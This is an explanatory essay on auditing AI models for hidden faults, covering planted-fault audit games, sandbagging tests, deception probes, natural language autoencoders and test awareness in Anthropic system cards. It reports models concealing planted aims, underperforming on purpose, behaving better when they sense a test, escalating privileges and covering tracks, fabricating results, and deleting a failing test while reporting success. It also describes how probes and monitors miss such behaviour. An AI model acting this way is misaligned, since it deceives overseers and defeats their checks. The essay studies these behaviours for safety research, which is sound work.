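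Christiano thinks that because developers can only reward and punish behaviour they observe, they may produce a model that still chases reward and has learned to avoid getting caught. ARC hopes to train models based on what they would do in situations that have never come up. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC staff member, describes the plan. Researchers would monitor a model's training, record each piece of structure as it forms in the weights, and use these records to improve a calculation of how the model behaves over a specified range of inputs. The calculation would produce a number, such as the probability of a catastrophic act, and developers would train the model to lower it.

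Calculating how often a model fails can reveal rare failures that testing would probably miss. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent random inputs, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fails whenever the total exceeds 52. If someone runs it 100,000 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that they will never see a failure. But they can work out from the weights that the total has a standard deviation of 10, so the model fails only when the total is more than 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 10 million runs. In real networks, each layer changes the shape of the distribution. For simple networks, ARC has a method that calculates a set of summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. Averaged over networks with random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computing than sampling. ARC conjectures that some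 such method exists for every architecture, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It gives an example from number theory, which is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a check of 1,000 of these numbers finds 520 pluses and 480 minuses. Ordinary sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the argument that pluses and minuses should balance and that one number's score can't be used to predict another's. It therefore uses the 1,000 checks only for the numbers checked and takes the rest to average zero. This gives 40/2³⁰, or practically zero, which is very close to the true average. A model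 may behave well only when it is watched, and the appeal of a mechanistic estimate is that it doesn't assume the good behaviour will continue at other times.

Such an estimate goes wrong when the starting argument misses something, and an argument about random weights would miss much of what is in a trained network. ARC's working assumption is that every surprising regularity has a reason, which researchers can find and add to the calculation. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could end up like that, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch training. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to arguments of this type that undetectable deception is possible in principle, but so are techniques that catch deception, and that the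 practical questions are which arrives first and whether the screening takes few enough resources to be used.

ARC's approach avoids Hendrycks's objection about size, because nobody would have to read the explanation. When a commenter asked how the approach would apply to a chess program, Christiano said that the output would never contain a statement such as "the model is not trying", but the calculated chance of winning would drop in games where the model wasn't trying. In the same way, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model began trying to take over. If the approach worked, it would also meet Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, because developers could train a model to lower the estimate without teaching it concealment. This would require that the model have no easier way to lower the estimate than becoming safer, and ARC has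 not yet shown that it can build such an estimate.

ARC also does not have one non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find structure and use it in an estimate. It has spent little time on real-world data, and little recently on what the models should be aligned to, which the account of its work describes as the most neglected part. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and one of its test models has only 432 parameters. A reader of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier outline, objected that the whole plan depends on a theory of explanation that no result yet supports. An ARC researcher has argued elsewhere that a formal theory of this kind would very likely be useful for something once it applied convincingly to neural networks, even if the larger plan failed.

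Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits as well, he expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers that an excellent result for a small organisation. If the idea is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

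## Tests on models with deliberately planted faults

Much of the disagreement about interpretability is over whether looking inside a model finds faults that its behaviour hides. Audits of ordinary released models can't settle this, because when an audit finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and see whether they find it.

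A red team chooses a fault, trains it into the model and checks that the model shows it. The team usually also trains the model not to reveal the fault when asked, because the audit would otherwise be too easy. A blue team of investigators then gets the model, some tools and a time limit. They report what they think is wrong, and a referee or an AI grader compares their report with the planted fault. To measure what a tool adds, researchers run the same audit with and without it.

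People can audit each model only once, because afterwards they know which fault was planted. AI agents can start afresh any number of times, which is one reason Anthropic began using them as auditors, according to its 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

### A model with one hidden aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as a human rater would. Their red team gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

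*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the red team planted the fault. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Anyone who chats with the model for long will notice some odd behaviour, but it is hard to work out that a single aim explains all of it.

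Three of the four human teams found the planted fault. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use a sparse autoencoder. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence for interpretability than they look, because the sparse autoencoder helped only if its training data had included the invented documents. With an autoencoder trained on other text, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. A developer who already has the data can search it directly, and a fault that arose by accident may not come from any such document.

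### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder is meant to get around this by translating activations into ordinary prose. Researchers build it from copies of the model they want to study:

1. The target model, which they leave unchanged, reads a text. They copy its activations *h* for one token at one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*, a few short paragraphs long.
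3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces *ĥ*, its guess at the original activations.

Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to make the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, writing several descriptions of the same activations and becoming more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction. If *h̄* is the average of all the activations, the score is

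1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

That objective doesn't require *z* to be readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Some early runs without it drifted into garbled text while their scores kept rising. To check the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only a little each time, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

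A readable description can still be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, cites a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Another description, of a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

These inventions probably have several causes. Training rewards a good reconstruction whether or not the description is true, and a false detail can still convey the right theme, as when naming the wrong Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right subject and then unrelated ones. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can guess at things the activations don't contain,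 whereas a probe is too simple to do so. The summaries it first learned from were also guesses, because the researchers had asked Opus to imagine what a model reading the text would be thinking about. More training does not seem to reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat.

An invented claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can catch by rereading the text. The researchers therefore trust themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and look for confirmation by other methods.

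One such method is to edit the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match, usually ending on "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something the model was using.

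The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Explaining a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor checking the agent that spent four days on a useless experiment would have to choose which parts of its transcript to examine this way.

### What the descriptions added to the audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden-aim model, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original audit. They trained the new tool and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. Without access to the training data, auditors with the new tool found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, while auditors without the tool found it in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a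 recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

This is good evidence that activations can show a motive that conversation rarely reveals. However, the auditors with the tool did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours, though they were better at connecting one they had already seen to its cause. This result fits Nanda's hope of explaining suspicious acts better than Amodei's hope of a scan that finds unsuspected faults.

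The audit also favoured the tool in some ways. The verbaliser started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held some information from the Oxford documents. A developer could do the same with a real model, but the copy's weights would hold less information about a fault that no document described. Earlier work had shown the researchers which layer to read, which somebody auditing for an unknown fault would not know. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

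Searching the training data still worked better than the new tool when the right data was available. Auditors that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once, and the new tool gave them no advantage. The tool did help auditors that could search all the training data. They did worse than the first group because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to begin.

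An agent with a success rate of 13 per cent may still be useful, because it is cheap to run again. If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with 26 per cent at a success rate of 3 per cent. In practice, runs of the same agent tend to repeat the same mistakes, and somebody would still have to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones.

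### Fifty-six models with fourteen faults

The result for one model may be weak evidence about others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 faults in four ways. The faults ranged from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. In one, which closely resembles the sabotage example, the model leaves loopholes in code that scores other AI systems.

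Half of the models learned their fault from sample conversations that displayed it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them to stop revealing the fault. Some learned only from examples of answers that kept it hidden, while others also learned from examples of revealing answers to avoid, which made this second group harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted fault. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. The most successful tools made the audited model write something other than a normal reply, such as the user's next message, while a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts. These tools work without access to the model's activations.

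| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer somebody else began | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty, which changes the activations | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty was the worst of the five internal tools. It made models report faults they didn't have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads. On average, internal tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40 to 47 per cent for the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and seen only discreet answers. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations with the same follow-up training. For the models that had also learned from bad examples, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

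Some gains were much larger than average. One model became sceptical whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. An auditor that could only chat with the model identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor noticed features for AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, it succeeded in 14. But two of the behavioural tools, which made the model write unusual text, worked as well as these internal ones. The auditor succeeded in 15 runs with each.

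These results support Segerie's argument that other methods do better, but they partly measure the auditor's skill. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The autoencoder gave a fair clue by showing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might get more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders, so their results don't show how well that method would do against so many faults.

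### Audits for deliberate underperformance

The agent in the sabotage example did worse work than it could have. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute ran audits for this fault, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the investigators lost badly.

The red team submitted five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had learned to imitate a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama unless its prompt began with a password. Oak did badly only at hacking exercises, and only when the prompt listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation. The other three models were sound but looked odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes changed language in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it seem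 bigger.

After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three sound models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. They had relied mostly on reading transcripts and on trying prompts that might bring out better work. Cedar's errors looked innocent because they were the kind a weaker model makes.

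The investigators had also trained probes on the activations of models told to pretend to be honest or dishonest before making a true or false statement. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell when somebody supplied the password. This is the clearest case in all these audits of internal evidence pointing to a fault that the model's behaviour concealed, but the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

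The investigators had some reason not to rely on the probes. Double negatives set the probes off in both Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when researchers later used a larger and more varied sample. On Oak, the probe scored no higher when the model was underperforming than when it wasn't. The investigators told Oak to do badly and saw that the probe did not react, so they ignored the probe on that model.

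The investigators were then allowed to train the models for a further 80 hours. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and watched for a suspicious jump in its results. This exposed Cedar and helped to clear Maple, but the investigators dropped their correct suspicion of Oak and finished with two right out of five. They did not have time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where Taylor and colleagues later found it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

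The training was better at removing underperformance than at proving it, because sound models sometimes improved too. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is. The training would help less with an agent doing original research, because nobody has a correct solution to train it on.

### Deception probes and their false alarms

Taylor and colleagues had too few models to calculate a reliable detection rate for the probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives rates for deception that arose without planting, in AI agents working under pressure. The probes ranked runs in which the agent falsified something above other runs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Yet a monitor has to set a threshold, and the detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms it allowed:

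| Target | False alarms on neutral turns | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or evasive answers | 2% | 35.9% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per turn may be too high, because an agent takes many turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 20-turn run with no falsification would trigger at least one about a third of the time. At 1 per cent per turn, that would fall to 18 per cent, but the probe would miss four out of five falsifying runs.

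The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but these probes examined the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of the agents' work. This method uses few resources and works when the deception leaves traces in the record. It could not detect an intention that did not show in anything Gemini wrote or did.

### Anthropic's own exercises

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for misalignment, mostly by testing its behaviour. It has tried out parts of this audit on models with planted faults and listed the results in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

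| Planted fault | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim of pleasing reward models, in Haiku 3.5 | Human teams | Found |
| Ten odd behaviours that instructions produced in Sonnet 3.5 | AI agent alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Subtle misalignment in four versions of Sonnet 4, from realistic training | AI agent, then a brief human review | All four rated worse than comparison models |
| Open sabotage by three versions of Sonnet 4.5 | Human with an AI agent | Found all three |
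| Code sabotage that begins only after repeated use of one memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

Counting the successes makes this record look more reassuring than it is. The red team worked extensively to hide the fault in only one case, the hidden-aim model. One of the three odd behaviours the agent missed was a passive form of research sandbagging, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary lack of ability.

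The result of an audit can depend heavily on the person reviewing the evidence. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five models, three of them saboteurs and two sound. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. Working from these, a human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours, using behavioural evidence alone. The agent's summaries pointed to only one saboteur, which had been asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It had emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the monitor fixed. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two saboteurs as well, but they were lost when it averaged over thousands of others.

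The audit that failed involved a model trained to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The auditors never created those conditions. Anthropic points out that its staff did not use models in that way at the time, and that its routine monitoring caught the sabotage when it happened. A scan of the model's activations during the audit might also have found nothing, because internal tools can only read computations the model is made to perform, and nothing in the audit prompted it to think about sabotage. Segerie raised this difficulty with Hubinger's example of the factory robot that has no plan for a jungle.

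### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model briefly on one narrow subject tends to change a small and readable part of its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Many models with planted faults were also trained on descriptions of those faults, which both behavioural and internal tools can recover.

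Planted faults may also be harder to find than real ones. Cedar was trained directly to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about doing so. A real model that reasoned about its strategy in writing might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to detect for that reason, or harder if it adapted to the investigators' methods.

Success rates depend heavily on how a fault is planted, even when the fault is the same. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. These figures would suggest an overall rate of about 48 per cent if nine in ten real faults resembled those planted by the easiest training and the rest resembled those planted by the hardest, or about 25 per cent if the proportions were reversed. Nobody knows the real mixture,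 or whether real faults resemble either kind.

These success rates are also unsuitable as detection rates in a risk model because the agents auditing the hidden-aim model and the *AuditBench* models knew that something was wrong and only had to say what. A developer auditing a new model does not know whether it has a fault. The agents were also given no sound models to audit, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. The UK institute's audits did include sound models, and the investigators lost in large part because of false accusations.

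The audits that include sound models are very small. An audit that catches only half of all open saboteurs would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three in a test of three. Planted faults are more useful for comparing tools on the same models and for exposing tools that fail. If double negatives can fool the probes, developers need to know that before relying on the probes, even if double negatives are rare in practice.

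The three saboteur models in Treutlein and colleagues' audit were also not trained to recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Some released models already seem to notice when they are being tested without saying so, and a dangerous model that did the same would be harder to catch than those three.

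## What internal evidence has shown in models prepared for release

When a tool indicates that a model prepared for release is hiding something, auditors have no planted fault to check the result against, so they must judge it by other evidence. Anthropic publishes such findings in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. Many of these findings concern test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated.

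### How test awareness spoils a score

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a quick experiment with a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

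A developer who had run only the version with the extra line would have measured Fable 5.2's cheating at 7 per cent, about a fifth of the rate without the line. An honest model could also have scored 7 per cent, so the developer could not have told from the score alone which kind of model it was. Few real tests open with such a line, but a model might infer the same thing from an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password.

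The result is tentative and comes from one task, as peralice says, but other tests by the same author raise a similar doubt. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of such traps, compared with about 30 per cent for the next most honest model. Yet it exploited flaws in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a staged scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one run it reasoned that the solution was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle".

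A bad score can therefore mislead too, and a model might mistake a real situation for a staged one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes scenarios in which the model is led to believe that its surroundings are simulated and then has a chance to do serious harm. Mythos 5, released in June, was significantly more likely to do the harm than Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. Test awareness can also inflate measures of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

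### Subtracting test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured misalignment fell to zero. Training might have made the model safer, or the model might have become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction linked to test awareness from the model's activations and ran the tests again. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent, so the earlier result had depended at least partly on what they removed.

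To find such a direction, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept they are after. In one prompt an agent realises that somebody is testing it, and in its partner a similar agent does not. In terms of the activations *h*, the direction is

*v* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it)

Whatever the pairs share, such as topic and length, cancels out. During the test, the researchers subtract *cv* from *h* at every token, where *c* sets the strength.

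Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains how the company chose these settings for an early version of that model. The researchers used one direction for recognising a test, one for knowing that somebody is monitoring the output, and one for behaving differently when observed. They applied these directions at every layer. They set the strength at about a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle of the model, because much higher strengths began to produce garbled or strange output.

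Any steering of that strength might disturb a model and make it misbehave, so the researchers compared the results with those from the unsteered model and from the model steered with meaningless directions. They built these directions from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If the train direction had also raised misbehaviour from zero to 8 per cent, the increase would have had nothing to do with tests.

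This control deals with general damage, but it doesn't show that the direction contains only test awareness. Stories in which an agent spots a test are likely to contain something suspicious, such as a request that no real employer would make. In that case

*v* ≈ test awareness + caution

and subtracting *v* removes some of both. A less cautious model would misbehave more in real situations as well, so the rise would reveal nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The train direction contains no caution, so it cannot rule this out. A better control would use pairs of prompts that differ in how dangerous they are and have nothing to do with tests. Researchers could also apply the test-awareness direction during tasks that the model already takes to be real, where removing awareness alone should change very little.

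The results for Mythos Preview strengthen this worry. Subtracting the directions made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested and moderately increased its misbehavior, though it still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering. The largest increase was in helping users do harm, which a loss of caution would also produce.

Steering raised the graders' deception scores only slightly, a change Anthropic calls a limited effect in one place and a modest increase in another. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even after steering. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were also limited. These three behaviours are the closest to control failure, so the results are mildly reassuring, though the steering may have left some of the model's test awareness in place.

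### Suspicions that models do not express

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into prose, to look for such cases during safety tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. In some runs it declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion, but the description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

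| Setting | Counted by | Signs of test awareness in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Test of destructive acts while coding | Transcript | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | Problem | 26% |
| Real chats on claude.ai | Transcript | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview's behavioural audit | Reply | 6.8% |
| Mythos Preview's behavioural audit | Conversation | About 29% |
| Mythos Preview in real coding sessions | Reply | 0.3% |

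The contrast between tests and real use is the most convincing part of these results. If the tool detected suspicion everywhere, it would have detected it in ordinary chats too. The tool might still be responding to drama, since real coding sessions are less dramatic than blackmail plots, and Anthropic accepts that it could raise more false alarms in high-stakes real work. But SWE-bench consists of ordinary programming problems, and it produced the highest figure of the three in its group. The model may have recognised a well-known benchmark, which is a form of test awareness but doesn't necessarily involve suspecting a trap.

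The rates are much less certain. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports signs of awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts. The system card gives almost the same figure for individual conversations, but reports awareness in more than half of the full investigations, each of which contains several conversations. Some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly. The same audit can produce a figure of 7, 29 or more than 50 per cent, depending on what is counted.

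The tool also seems to have missed many cases. According to the summary, the model stated its suspicion in 1.1 per cent of replies, but the tool detected awareness in only 0.3 of those 1.1 percentage points, missing nearly three quarters of the stated cases. One likely reason is that the researchers examined only the token just before each reply, and a model may become suspicious while it is reasoning. If the tool missed unstated awareness equally often, the true share would be about a quarter of replies. This is a rough guess, since stated and unstated awareness may look different in the activations.

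Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness from pairs of prompts. Its results were noisy and only weakly related to those of the other tool, so at least one of the two is a poor measure. This also slightly weakens the evidence from the steering experiments, because the researchers found the steering directions in much the same way.

Mythos Preview recognised some kinds of scenario as tests especially often, including threats of shutdown, high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, and the discovery of wrongdoing during a routine task. Auditors most need to see honest behaviour in situations like these, which are hard to stage convincingly. The model did not score noticeably better on them than on other scenarios, but that comparison is weak because the scenarios also differ in how tempting it is to misbehave.

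Mythos 5.2, the latest model with a published system card, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the awareness seemed to shape a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

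In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema cites these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge's opinion that the suspicion of being tested shaped a choice does not show that the model would have chosen differently without it.

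A rough calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of all transcripts but never in the 43 per cent where it recognises the test. Its rate in the remaining transcripts is 2 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5 per cent. If those transcripts are typical, the audit understates the problem by less than half, which a developer could allow for. But if the model would misbehave mainly in shutdown and high-autonomy scenarios, and recognises nearly all of them as tests, the audit could miss almost all of the misbehaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

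### What is active during reckless acts

Internal evidence can also help explain misbehaviour people have already seen. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file, where it would run with greater privileges. The model made the code disable itself afterwards and wrote a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean.

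The comment could have been sincere, but a cover-up is more likely than innocent tidying. As the model wrote the code, features that Anthropic had labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment were active. A second tool described the activations as "cleanup to avoid detection", and the model's behaviour also suggested a cover-up.

In another session, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so this was probably an accident. Once the answer was visible, features related to cheating became active, and the model submitted the leaked figure and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Most of this was clear from its written reasoning, where it said the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".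 The internal evidence mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the deliberate concealment that followed.

Labels can make a feature look more incriminating than it is. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features labelled as relating to secrecy and policy violations were active as it did so, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

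In a stranger result, steering a feature in either direction made the model search less for credentials. A user had asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no credentials for signing. It eventually tried to extract some from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active near the end of this attempt. When researchers subtracted the feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and worked by ordinary means. When they added it, the model searched less because it more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

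If the feature were simply a tendency to write unsafe code, adding it should have made matters worse. Anthropic thinks it represents both the idea of the act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval outweighs the idea when the feature is strong. The emotions with directions most similar to the feature's were all unpleasant, such as disgust, but this is weak support because the similarity was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. Whatever the explanation, a developer who removed the feature because of its label might in some cases remove what makes the model refuse.

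The best causal evidence concerns destructive acts, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the act and had the model continue them many times. Adding directions for pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful", to the model's activations made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Directions for frustration or for a cautious character had the opposite effect.

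The researchers then found that, in transcripts produced without steering, the pleasant emotions were more active before destructive acts than before harmless pauses for thought. Damage from steering cannot explain this pattern. The test-awareness results would be more convincing if a similar comparison of unsteered runs of the same scenario showed that the model behaves worse when its test awareness is naturally lower.

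An AI investigator used natural language autoencoders to look for places where Mythos 5.1's activations suggested something its words left out. In one session, the model had no way to run code, but it rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". According to the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations, it was inventing the experiment. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model had decided on a harmful act before reasoning about whether to take it, or that it knew it was failing a test of whether it would refuse.

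Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in earlier models and did not consider any of it a sign of significant misalignment. The findings can't show how common such behaviour is, because they came mostly from an early version's transcripts, which behavioural monitoring had already flagged.

### Which inferences hold up

The inference that models recognise tests more often than they say they do is well supported, because it rests on a large difference between tests and real use that would remain even if many individual descriptions were wrong.

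The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that the score of zero was fragile, and that Anthropic was right not to treat it as proof of good behaviour. But 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It is too high if the subtraction also removed caution, and too low if the model still partly recognised the tests. Steering can also create symptoms, as steering towards honesty did in *AuditBench*.

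Claims about what a model knew need the most care. The transcript was enough to show that the model invented the game result, since it could not run anything. The description adds that the model knew it had invented the result, which would distinguish lying from confusion. But the tool that writes the descriptions may just be giving the obvious interpretation of the transcript. Researchers could test this on cases where a model honestly but wrongly believed it had run an experiment. If the descriptions still mentioned fabrication, they would be describing the text and not what the model knew.

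Interpretability tools sometimes give conflicting results. In one training run, Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its fix had broken and reported success. Descriptions of its activations mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions, because there were so many of them, and to think the autoencoder was at fault. However, repeated readings from one tool can share the same error, and the prompt had already stated what the model would be rewarded for.

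A reading of a model's internals is more credible when it leads to something that people can check without the tool. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. Internal methods do not always find the cause of a behaviour. Researchers could not trace the growth of some of Mythos Preview's bad habits during training to particular features, but in some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

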